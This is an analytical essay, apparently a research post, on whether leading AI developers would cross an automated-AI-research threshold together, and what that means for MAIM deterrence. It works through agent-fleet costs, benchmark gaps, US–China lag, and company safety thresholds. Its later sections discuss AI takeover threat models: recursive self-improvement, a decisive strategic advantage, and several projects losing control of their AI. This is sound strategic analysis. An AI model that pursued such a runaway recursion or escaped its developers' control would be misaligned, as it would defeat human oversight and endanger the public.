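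That is roughly what experts described in 2025. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reported that most of those it consulted thought companies' internal models were one release ahead of their public ones. In the same article, Tom Davidson of Forethought Research warned that secrecy might become normal once AI systems drove most research progress. The limits on Fable 5 were a small move in that direction, since Anthropic sold the model but withheld one of its uses. Some participants had expected Washington to intervene to widen access, but it intervened to restrict it.

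### What would a research fleet cost?

A developer can have access to a coding agent without being able to run thousands of them continuously. The illustration in *Superintelligence Strategy* involves 10,000 AIs, so the cost to a developer that had to buy that many is worth estimating.

One approach is to start from the price of Fable 5.2 and assume that each agent writes 50 tokens a second, since Anthropic's announcement gives the model's speed only relative to its predecessor.

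- In an hour, one agent writes 50 × 3,600 = 180,000 tokens.
- At $40 per million output tokens, that costs $7.20.
- Ten thousand agents cost $72,000 an hour.

This leaves out the cost of what the agents read. At list prices, reading five new tokens costs as much as writing one, so an agent that read five times as much as it wrote would cost $14.40 an hour. Agents also reread a lot of material the model has already processed, and Anthropic cut the charge for that by 75% in September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

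The other approach uses a real experiment. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude agents had worked on an open problem in AI safety for a total of 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing, or about $22.50 per agent-hour.

| | From the price of output tokens | From Anthropic's experiment |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, one hour | $7.20 | $22.50 |
| 10,000 agents, one hour | $72,000 | $225,000 |
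| 10,000 agents, one day | $1.7 million | $5.4 million |
| 10,000 agents, one year | $631 million | $1.97 billion |

The true cost could be well outside this range. Doubling the assumed speed would double the first estimate. Faster agents can also cost more for the same work. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the model's fast mode generates text up to 2.5 times as quickly but costs twice as much per token. At full speed, the fleet's output would then cost about $3.2 billion a year. But Fable's basic prices fell by 20% between September and November, and a developer that runs its own model pays for chips and electricity instead of a rival's retail price.

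Even so, the leading developers could afford the fleet for a long time at the estimated cost, though most universities and startups could not. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported in June that DeepSeek expected to raise $7.4 billion in its first funding round, which would pay for the fleet for several years at either rate in the table.

A fleet this large would be hard to hide from the company selling the tokens. The American agencies advise AI companies to watch for usage on the scale of a large enterprise and for new accounts that immediately reach their limits. A supplier that enforced its terms would probably cut off a competitor well before the competitor's bill reached hundreds of millions of dollars. A developer that wanted a dependable research fleet would therefore need its own model, or an open one, and the chips to run it.

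### Who has the computing power?

Agents are only part of the expense of AI research, which also requires experiments. Many of these consist of training models, and the table includes little or none of what that costs at the frontier. Ten thousand agents with few chips to experiment on would spend much of their time waiting. In 11 interviews, interviewees told Field and colleagues that computing power might limit automated research. Davidson told Transformer that this limit was the strongest objection to the idea of a rapid intelligence explosion.

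Computing power is much less evenly spread than access to coding agents. Epoch AI's data for the first half of 2025 placed about three quarters of the computing power of known AI supercomputers in the United States and about 15% in China. The dataset covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world total, and the shares may have changed since. But the US lead is consistent with what Chinese developers report. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive to companies short of computing power because they can reuse the result of one expensive query to an American model many times. In November 2026 the US government announced further restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.

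The division among individual companies is harder to establish because they rarely publish comparable totals. The leaders all appear to have far more than 10,000 agents would need. That fleet is small compared with the millions of researchers in the estimate from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, which matters for any proposal to define the threshold by the number of agents.

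A simultaneous crossing is still possible under this distribution. A Chinese developer with a fraction of an American company's chips might still run enough agents to pass a fixed threshold in the same month. It would have fewer chips for experiments, though, so its research would probably accelerate less. Outside the United States and China, a developer that depends on purchased access might automate most of its programming but never have the means to start a recursion.

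### Automated coding is not automated research

Anthropic's own figures show that an AI can write most of a company's code while leading much less of its research and development. In a securities filing in October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August. The two measurements are a month apart, so timing explains little of the difference.

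The share of code an AI writes is different from the share of research it leads. If a researcher chooses the question, designs the experiment, asks Claude to write all of the code, and then judges the results, Claude has written 100% of the code but led none of the research. The share of code can also overstate how much faster the work goes. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures quantity, not quality.

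Claude does best when someone else has set the goal. In one recurring test, Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup. In the 800-hour experiment, agents and human researchers studied whether a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. Each team was scored on how much it recovered of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best performance. Two human researchers recovered 23% in about a week, and the agents recovered 97%. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

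The evidence on judgment is more mixed. Anthropic took 129 moments in which its researchers had pursued an unhelpful direction and asked various models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session had turned out, compared the models' suggestions with the researchers' choices. Mythos Preview's suggestion beat the human choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. This suggests that the models are improving, but it doesn't show that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers in general, because the company picked moments when people had chosen badly.

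A competitor that buys the same agent can expect to automate much of its programming fairly soon, but the purchase would not give it Anthropic's computing power or its researchers' judgment about which experiments are worth running. Anthropic thinks its advantage in judgment may not last, because AI systems could eventually learn this skill too, as they have learned others they once lacked. If they do, a model on general sale could take its buyers much closer to full research automation than today's agents do, unless suppliers refuse to sell it for that use.

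## How close together are the leading developers?

Nobody has yet crossed the threshold that MAIM's proponents have in mind, so any estimate of the crossing window must start from the current gaps between developers. Judging by test scores, Anthropic and OpenAI are from days to about four months apart, and the best Chinese developers are roughly four to eight months behind the American leaders. The companies' reports on automating their own research are much harder to compare.

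### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark that separates two AI models one year is often too easy for both the next. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by combining many benchmarks into a single scale of general ability. Epoch AI gives each model an ability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*. It fits all of these together so that the predicted scores match the real ones as closely as possible. For one model on one benchmark, the prediction is

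score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should therefore score 50% on it. Because different models have taken overlapping sets of benchmarks, the fit can estimate each benchmark's difficulty, and nobody has to set it by hand. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get an overall score.

Only differences between index scores are meaningful, because Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. When the index launched, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of software tasks that a model could complete, as measured by the evaluation organization METR. Anthropic estimates that this length has recently doubled about every four months, which fits well with how fast scores have been rising.

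The index is an imperfect measure of how close the developers are. Developers can tune their models to well-known benchmarks, and there is some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. The index also measures one model's general ability, not the ability to run a research program. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met Epoch's standard for an employee.

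### From points to months

The best score rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024 to June 2026, according to Epoch AI. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 when Anthropic released it on November 9, 2026, beating the previous record of 169, set by GPT-6 Astra. At 14 points a year, a five-point gain takes a little over four months.

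The four-month gap measures how long the record would normally take to rise by five points, not how long OpenAI would need to catch up. On November 17, eight days after the gap appeared, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which roughly tied with Fable 5.2. OpenAI caught up this quickly because it had been working on the model since before the gap appeared.

The conversion is also imprecise. The 90% intervals around the leading models' scores extend about three points either way, or two to three months of progress. Epoch AI revises scores as new results come in. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a score of 166 for the model, three points below the later figure. In November, Epoch AI adopted a new statistical method that estimates the probability that one model is better than another. Bogaart and colleagues give GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being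 more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1.

The pace may also have changed. Epoch AI's trend line predicted a record of about 168 for early November, with a 90% range up to about 174, and Fable 5.2 scored at the top of that range. The record rose at a rate of nearly 23 points a year between GPT-5.4 Pro in March (158.6) and Fable 5.2 in November. At that rate, a five-point rise would take about two and a half months, though two models are weak evidence of a trend and the change of method adds some noise.

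The leading developers are also close on other measures. On the testing company Artificial Analysis' index, GPT-6.2 Astra came second to Fable 5.2, a couple of points ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored 60 (Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026)). The order can differ by field. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra led overall and in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, by 164 to 167. Software engineering matters more for automating AI research, so the company with the best overall score won't necessarily cross the automation threshold first.

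Long leads have become rare. GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for about a year after March 2023, and Epoch AI found that the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. In 2026 Anthropic took first place from OpenAI in June, lost it in September and regained it in November. If this pattern held, one company would reach a given level of ability within about three months of the other, and possibly within days.

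The table extends the comparison to the eight developers with the highest Epoch AI scores in mid-August 2026. The last column converts each gap in score into time, at 14 points a year.

| Developer | Best model | Released | ECI | Months behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | June 9 | 162.5 | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | April 23 | 161.7 | 0.7 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | July 16 | 157.3 | 4.4 |
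| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 13 | 157.1 | 4.6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | August 2 | 156.4 | 5.2 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | August 12 | 156.2 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | August 13 | 155.2 | 6.3 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | August 5 | 155.2 | 6.3 |

Eight companies in two countries were within about six months of one another. Three Chinese companies were level with Google, xAI and Meta, and all six were well behind Anthropic and OpenAI. The order among those six means little, because the intervals around their scores overlap. Google's place is probably too low, since its entry is from Flash, its cheaper line, and Gemini 4 has come out since.

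### How far behind are Chinese developers?

Deterrence between states depends on the time between the first American crossing and the first Chinese one. Epoch AI estimates the current lag by taking the best Chinese model on a given day and finding the last day when the best American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months. It ranged from four to 14 months and was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first overtook GPT-4.

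The same method applies to the scores through August 2026. On July 15, the best Chinese model was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, at 153.6. American models had clearly passed that level on December 11, 2025, so the lag was seven months. On July 16, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scored 157.3, a level American models had passed on March 5. The lag fell to 4.4 months. It then began to grow again by a day each day, as it does between strong Chinese releases.

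Anthropic and OpenAI have since raised the record by more than 11 points, so the summer's figures may understate the Chinese developers' lag. Even if no Chinese developer had improved on Kimi K3 by November 9, the lag by this method would have been just over eight months at most. Converting the gap in points to months at the old trend would give 14 months, which overstates the lag because American models had been improving faster than that trend.

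Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, so estimates of how far open models trail closed ones offer a cross-check. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open models had trailed by an average of four months since January, and put the gap in scores at eight points. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology site, gives a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points for that gap. If scores rise 14 points a year, an eight-point gap equals a lag of nearly seven months. The two estimates would match only if scores rose steadily, but they rise in jumps.

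The choice of index matters just as much. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used Artificial Analysis' index and found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model released in June, matched GPT-5.4, which had come out 3.4 months earlier. On the ECI, the first American model to reach GLM-5.2's score was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released seven months before GLM-5.2.

Estimates of the lag in hacking ability fall in the same range. The UK government's AI security institute found that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put this lag at six to seven months.

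A lag in past scores is only a guide to the crossing window. If the threshold is fixed, the window depends on how quickly the follower covers the remaining distance:

crossing window = follower's gap to the threshold when the leader crosses ÷ follower's rate of progress

The leader's pace after crossing doesn't appear in this formula. A recursion could carry the leader far ahead without delaying the follower's crossing. Moonshot's best score rose from 146.1 to 157.3 between November 2025 and July 2026, or about 16 points a year. At that rate, a developer five points short would cross in under four months, while one gaining seven points a year would take more than eight months. Losing access to American models or chips could slow a follower to that pace.

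The follower also needs chips, and Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

A reasonable estimate is that American companies would cross the threshold four to eight months before Chinese companies, though the upper figure is less certain. If a government took three months to respond to the first crossing, probably only American companies would have crossed by then, but if it took nine, Chinese companies probably would have too.

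### What the companies say about their own research

Scores measure the models' abilities, but a government would also want to know what each company has delegated to them. The leading companies have set thresholds for this in their safety policies, which commit them to extra precautions when a model becomes dangerous enough. The definitions below come from the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The companies revise these documents periodically.

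| Company | Threshold | What it takes to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | The effect of giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI | Critical | Fully automated AI research, shown by a superhuman research agent or by a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for months |
| Anthropic | AI R&D-4 | Fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company |
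| Anthropic | AI R&D-5 | A dramatic acceleration in the growth of effective computing power used for training |
| Google DeepMind | Acceleration | AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate because of AI's help |
| Google DeepMind | Automation | Fully automating the work of any team at Google that improves AI, at a similar cost |

OpenAI's lower threshold concerns making people more productive, while Anthropic's concerns replacing a junior employee. Google's automation threshold requires replacing whole teams for not much more than they cost. A model could cross OpenAI's lower threshold and still fall well short of both of Google's. Only OpenAI's Critical level and Google's automation level come close to describing an intelligence recursion, and neither specifies a large population of AIs.

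In November 2026, whether its models reached the High level for self-improvement in AI research was apparently still an open question for OpenAI. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on September 3, opens with the seven most important points about the model's safety. The first is that Astra reached the Critical level for hacking, and none of the seven concerns self-improvement. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, includes tests of whether a model reaches High on self-improvement, while its hacking tests are for Critical. The list of tests doesn't show what OpenAI concluded from them.

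Three days after releasing Astra, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", according to the forecasting service FutureSearch. A year earlier, Altman had set deadlines of September 2026 for the intern and March 2028 for a true automated AI researcher. "Intern" is not a level in OpenAI's safety framework, and it is unclear how much supervision the system needs. FutureSearch gave a 43% chance that the announcement met a stricter milestone, which required the system to be "autonomous".

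Anthropic has been more specific about how much work Claude does, reporting in September that it led 26% of the company's research and development under supervision. That figure doesn't settle whether Claude can do an entry-level researcher's job, because the answer may depend on how the definition is read.

Google's most recent report, the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, lists both of the company's machine-learning research levels as not reached. FutureSearch estimates about a 31% chance that Google will report reaching one of them before the end of 2027.

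Taken alone, these reports might suggest that OpenAI was well ahead of Google, but Artificial Analysis' scores suggest a much smaller difference. Some of the contrast in the reports may be real, since companies can organize their research differently around similar models, but much of it probably comes from differences in definitions.

### Biological risk as a test case

In 2025 the same three companies faced similar decisions about models that could substantially help people with limited expertise make biological or other weapons capable of mass harm. Each had a threshold for such models, and all three have published the results.

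- On May 22, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stricter safeguards that its policy required for this danger. It had not established that the model had reached the threshold, but it could no longer rule that out.
- On July 17, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent and treated it as High for biological risk. This was also a precaution, since the company had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.
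- On August 1, Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and reported that it had set off an early-warning alert, which Google places below the threshold itself.

The first two dates are 56 days apart. All three fall within 71 days, which is the crossing window if an alert and two precautions count as crossings. Counting warnings too would stretch the window to more than five months, because OpenAI said in February 2025 that its models were on the cusp of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats.

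The order of the declarations was a poor guide to general ability. Anthropic declared first, for Claude Opus 4, which Epoch AI later scored at 143.0 on the ECI. OpenAI's o3 had by then been on sale for five weeks without a High rating for biological risk, but it scored 147.1, and the intervals around the two scores don't overlap. Opus 4 may have been better at biology than its overall score implies, but it is at least as likely that Anthropic declared first because its rule required it to act once it could not exclude the danger.

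Companies also tend to make these declarations when they release a model. A developer might reach the threshold in March, spend the spring on testing and safeguards, and report it in July. A rival that reached it in May and released its model immediately would appear to have crossed first.

Companies have incentives to declare early as well as late. A declaration commits a company to costly safeguards and may attract regulators, which are reasons to delay. It can also advertise a product or fulfill a public promise, as OpenAI's research intern did. Under MAIM the pressure to delay would be far stronger, because a company that announced full automation would risk sabotage by rivals. Companies made the biological declarations without that threat, so a government shouldn't assume they would be as forthcoming about full automation.

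The ten weeks are also more informative about companies than about states, because all three developers are based in the United States or Britain, hire from the same pool of researchers and publish under similar expectations. Comparing them with Chinese developers would require either declarations against thresholds that outsiders could interpret or access to the models before release.

### Unreleased models and state projects

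All of the scores above are for models that outsiders could test. Developers use their best models before outsiders can, and a recursion would begin during that period. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in The Batch, notes that nobody could independently evaluate Claude Mythos 5 because Anthropic had not released it publicly. Even the public version, Fable 5, was hard to score. Because of its safeguards, it passed about 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis' index to an older model, so testers had to decide whether to count those answers.

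*Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reported in early November that a research system running on an unreleased Anthropic model had proved a quantum conjecture from 2008. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 two days later, and the model may have been one of those. If so, the unreleased model was only briefly ahead of Anthropic's public ones. If it was a stronger model, the public scores from that week understated Anthropic's position by an unknown amount.

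If the leading company holds its models back longer than its rivals do, release dates understate its lead. Suppose an American company uses a model internally for three months before release, while a Chinese company publishes its model as soon as it is ready. A lag of 4.4 months between the releases then means a lag of 7.4 months between the laboratories. If the Chinese company also waits three months, the two delays cancel out. Outsiders can rarely tell whether the delays are equal.

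It is even harder to tell how advanced state projects are. A government that trained a model in secret would have no reason to submit it to public benchmarks, and a military project might aim for a narrow set of skills that the ECI would score poorly. Any government with enough chips can run the best open-weight model, so its starting point is no more than about four to seven months behind the closed models on sale. Public evidence puts no limit on how far ahead of those models a state project could be.

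## If everyone crosses together, is there still anything to deter?

MAIM's proponents want to deter recursions partly because they could give a single state a strategic monopoly. If every leading developer crossed the threshold within a few weeks, the threat of attack would have no clear target, but perhaps nobody would gain a monopoly either. A government that expected to stay level with its rivals would have much less to fear from them and little reason to risk a war by attacking their data centers.

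Adam Khoja accepts part of this, but writes in a comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article that a state's security depends on the gap in capability between it and its rival, not on the level either has reached. If both sides could be highly confident that the gap would stay small throughout, they would have less incentive to sabotage each other. But a small gap in time can become a large gap in capability once progress speeds up. Khoja thinks this makes an attempted recursion a bid for dominance, which other kinds of AI development might not be.

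The argument is that a lead in time becomes a lead in capability, which then becomes a lead in power. The first step is mostly arithmetic, but Wildeford and Delaney doubt the second. They think, though nobody can test it yet, that a country behind in AI could probably still harden its nuclear forces well enough to retaliate after an attack, so its rival would not have a monopoly even with much better AI.

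### How a two-month lead could grow

Suppose two projects follow the same path, one two months behind the other. At today's pace, the leader is ahead by two months of progress. If a recursion makes research ten times as fast, the leader makes 20 months' worth of today's progress in those two months. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses the same tenfold figure to show how a recursion could fit a decade of AI development into a year. The four to eight months that now separate American and Chinese developers would then amount to roughly three to seven years of progress at today's pace.

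A lead is easier to interpret as a ratio of efficiency than as months of progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates that AI algorithms have recently become about 2.5 times as efficient each year. At that rate, a two-month lead makes the leader's algorithms 17% more efficient than the follower's. If progress were ten times as fast, the same lead would make them 4.6 times as efficient.

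What happens next depends on whether growth stays at the new pace or keeps accelerating. Under steady exponential growth at rate *g*, capability is *A*(*t*) = e^(*gt*), and the ratio between a leader and a follower who is *L* months behind is

*A*(*t*) / *A*(*t* − *L*) = e^(*gL*)

The formula doesn't depend on time, so after jumping when research speeds up, the ratio stays constant. If capability grew more slowly, for example linearly, the ratio would shrink toward 1.

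Accelerating growth behaves differently. A simple example, with *t* in months, is

*A*(*t*) = 1 / (1 − *t*/12)

| Month | Leader | Follower, two months behind | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.17 |
| 6 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 6.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| 11 | 12.00 | 4.00 | 3.00 |

The follower is two months behind in every row, and its own progress is accelerating, yet it falls further behind. On this curve the ratio equals 1 + *L*/(12 − *t*), so it depends on the lag relative to the time left before month 12. A four-month lag would give a ratio of 3 at month 10 and 5 at month 11.

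The example is extreme. Capability becomes infinite at month 12, which can't happen, and the growth rate doubles every time capability doubles, which makes no allowance for research getting harder. If the two projects start at the same pace but each doubling of capability raises the growth rate by only about 40%, the ratio takes 19 months instead of ten to reach 2. Governments would have more time to respond, but the gap would still widen.

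Two projects could also cross on the same day and then progress at different rates. If one has enough chips to speed up its research tenfold and the other only fivefold, six months later the first will have made 60 months of ordinary progress and the second 30. That 30-month gap is more than twice the longest lag between the best American and Chinese models since 2023. The fivefold figure is only an illustration, but the United States does have several times as much AI computing power as China, so equal acceleration would be surprising.

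### What could close the gap again

A ceiling on capability would let the follower catch up. Suppose that no AI in the example above can rise past 12, the level the leader reaches at month 11. The leader stops there while the follower keeps improving, so the ratio of their capabilities falls from 3 at month 11 to 2 at month 12 and 1 at month 13. The leader is at least twice as capable as the follower for only two months, from month 10 to month 12, which is as long as the original lag.

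Whether two months is long enough to matter depends on what the leader could do in that time. Stealing a rival's secrets or disabling its networks might take days. Building a missile defense would take much longer, however good the design. But a government might still fear even a short period of weakness. Fear of what a rival was about to become has led people to consider preventive action before. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s.

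Shared discoveries would also narrow the gap. Suppose the leader has kept 100 useful discoveries secret and the follower makes ten a month, so the follower needs ten months to catch up. If AI lets the follower make 100 a month, it needs only one month. The leader can then keep its ten-month lead only by increasing its secret discoveries to 1,000, which will be difficult if most of its new ideas soon reach the public through products, papers or departing staff.

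Theft can narrow the gap even faster. A follower that always had a copy of the leader's model from a month earlier would never be more than a month behind, and in the example the ratio at month 11 would be 2 instead of 3. Khoja suggests that stealing a model's weights is arguably a kind of maiming attack, since it reduces the gap between states. It is an unusual one, because it doesn't slow the leader and it leaves two projects at the higher level.

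### Would one project pull ahead?

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom asked whether the leading AI project would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning one large enough for complete world domination. His answer, in chapter 5, depends on how long the rise to superintelligence takes compared with the usual lag between projects. If the rise takes days and the nearest rival is months behind, the leader will finish alone. If it takes decades, several projects will probably go through it together. If it takes months or a few years, either could happen, and most recent modeling points to that middle range. *The polarity problem* adds that, for the leader to dominate, its rivals must also be too weak to defend themselves by the time it has gained its power.

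The economist Robin Hanson argued for a more even outcome in a 2008 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of the single-project view. In Hanson's account, progress comes from many modest innovations that competitors buy, copy or find independently, so a project that gets ahead tends to pull others along. Katja Grace (2014) argued in *Superintelligence 7*, an online reading group on Bostrom's book, that until an AI project does most of its own improving, most of its improvement comes from the rest of the world, which is therefore probably improving about as fast.

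The sale of coding agents and Chinese developers' copying of American models both support Hanson's view, at least for the period before the threshold. They are weaker evidence about what happens afterward, since a developer in the middle of recursive self-improvement would probably keep its best model to itself.

In the same reading group, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that very fast change could give one project a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised everyone else. If change were slower, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. He thought a company that came to dominate the economy would be more likely to have its assets seized than to conquer anyone.

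*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that gradual progress could also produce a winner. Over the past three centuries, a great power with a 30-year technological lead could sometimes have beaten the whole world. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. If progress ran 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of between about four months and three years would give the same advantage. Spying would not speed up as much, because people and institutions would be much the same. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union took four more years to build a bomb.

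Kokotajlo later accepted that this argument confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. As in the example of the 100 secrets, faster progress shortens a lead in time unless the leader also builds up secrets faster. Kokotajlo still thought that a shorter lead would be enough to dominate. The dispute is therefore largely about how much of a leading project's progress comes from its own work and stays secret. A company that relies on published research, hired staff and customers' money may not be able to keep much secret, but a government project with its own chips and budget might.

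In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) modeled economic competition between a leading bloc and a following bloc in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and their hardware. Sytsma gave the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and ran 4,000 simulations of the next 20 years under widely varying assumptions. The two blocs converged in only about a fifth of them. The leader's income reached 100 times the follower's in 39–46% of runs with a three-month head start, depending on how quickly investment responded, and in 58–62% with a 24-month head start. Cutting the head start from 24 months to three therefore reduced the share of these extreme outcomes by only about a quarter to a third.

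This result depends heavily on Sytsma's assumptions, which weakens it as evidence against the parity reply. The technological lead was self-reinforcing in 96% of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap, and Sytsma had chosen a range of values that made it self-reinforcing in about five-eighths of all runs. Sytsma set the top of that range by assuming that only the leader had automated its research. Such a high value is harder to justify if both blocs have done so, although the curve in the table shows that a gap can still grow when both sides accelerate.

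Sytsma's results on timing are more useful. In the simulations, the follower acted once the leader's income was five times its own, using measures such as restricting the leader's access to chips. When the technological lead was self-reinforcing, even the strongest of these measures prevented a 100-fold gap in only about 12% of cases, or about 25% if the follower acted earlier. When the lead was not self-reinforcing, the same measures worked 93% of the time. None of them was a maiming attack, which might do more damage, but the results suggest that a government that waits for proof of a dangerous gap may act too late.

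### Does automated research accelerate?

If two projects follow the same path, the gap between them widens only if progress accelerates. Whether parity would last therefore depends partly on how fast research gets harder.

Tadepalli separates two kinds of AI progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research a given amount of computing power yields on those tasks. A self-sustaining acceleration needs both. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit how fast research can go. Without efficiency gains, developers must spread the same computing power over more and more tasks as capability improves, and the supply of AI labor doesn't grow.

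Each kind of progress has its own version of *r*, the returns to research effort, and both must exceed 1. For efficiency, *r* is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research staff:

0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

Each doubling of total research effort has made AI about 2.1 times as efficient, just above the break-even point of 2. The 95% interval for the efficiency ratio runs from 0.45 to 2.52. The ratio for capability is 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. Both ratios exceeded 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence.

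At a ratio of 1.07, growth would be close to steady exponential and a two-month lead would widen very slowly after the initial jump, while at 2.5 it would widen quickly. Published estimates from particular fields don't settle the ratio. Most are above 1, but Tadepalli lists one of 0.83 for computer chess. The speed of efficiency progress is the largest source of uncertainty in the model about whether an explosion occurs, accounting for 45% of it. Measurements of that speed differ by a factor of ten.

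A shortage of computing power could also slow progress. Tadepalli counts the chips that run AI researchers but not the ones they need for experiments. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether experiments must grow that way. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises the similar problem that some innovations may depend on training at larger scale. Automated researchers might find ways around these limits. If they didn't, the country with the fewest chips would slow down most, so a shortage might not preserve parity.

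Skeptics also doubt that research can speed up this much. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* (2025) describes research as messy, full of hunches and lucky finds, and predicts that companies would not hand billions of dollars of computing to AI researchers. That prediction has held up poorly, now that Claude leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development. But the messiness of research is still a fair reason to doubt that more AI labor will bring proportionally more insight. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) disagrees, suggesting that the growing difficulty of research may slow progress only slightly once AI systems are useful researchers.

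Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thinks an acceleration in AI progress driven by Anthropic could already be under way, but that it is too early to tell. An acceleration confined to one company would work against parity between labs.

Khoja's condition for relaxing was high confidence that the gap would stay small, and this evidence doesn't justify that confidence. The central estimates are compatible with both a two-month lead that hardly grows and one that becomes decisive within a year or two. A government would also have to guess at secret projects that no benchmark covers. Simultaneous crossing weakens the fear of a monopoly, perhaps by a lot, but a cautious government would still have some reason to stop a rival's recursion.

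### More projects, more chances to lose control

Parity does not reduce the risk that a rival will lose control of its project, which is the other reason for deterrence. Even the project in last place could lose control.

If each of *n* projects has an independent chance *p* of losing control, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With six projects and a risk of 5% each, that is 1 − 0.95^6, or about 26%.

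| Risk for each project | One project | Three projects | Six projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 3% | 6% |
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 26% |
| 20% | 20% | 49% | 74% |

These percentages are illustrative, because nobody can reliably estimate the real ones. Hendrycks and colleagues are far more pessimistic and expect a full-speed recursion to end in loss of control by default, even with the best existing safeguards. If they are right, the number of projects matters less, because the first one alone would probably cause disaster. Simultaneous crossing adds the most danger when each project is fairly safe on its own.

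Hendrycks and colleagues cite the physicist Arthur Compton, who set three in a million as the highest acceptable chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. Six AI projects could together meet that standard only if each kept its risk below about one in two million. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that governments would accept risks above 10% to avoid falling behind, and they liken several powers doing so to "global Russian roulette".

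The calculation treats the projects as independent, but many of them would share tools. They might use the same coding agents, train on one another's outputs or build on the same open model. In the extreme case, the only source of risk is a hidden flaw that all six share. The chance that at least one loses control is then only 5%, but all six would lose control together.

A mixed case is more realistic. Suppose there is a 3% chance that a shared flaw makes every project fail, and each project has enough separate risk to bring its total to 5%. The chance of at least one loss of control is then about 14%, well below the 26% for independent projects. But the chance that all six fail rises from about one in 64 million to at least 3%. Shared tools therefore reduce the chance of any loss of control but make it much more likely that every project fails, leaving no unaffected developer to help contain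 the disaster.

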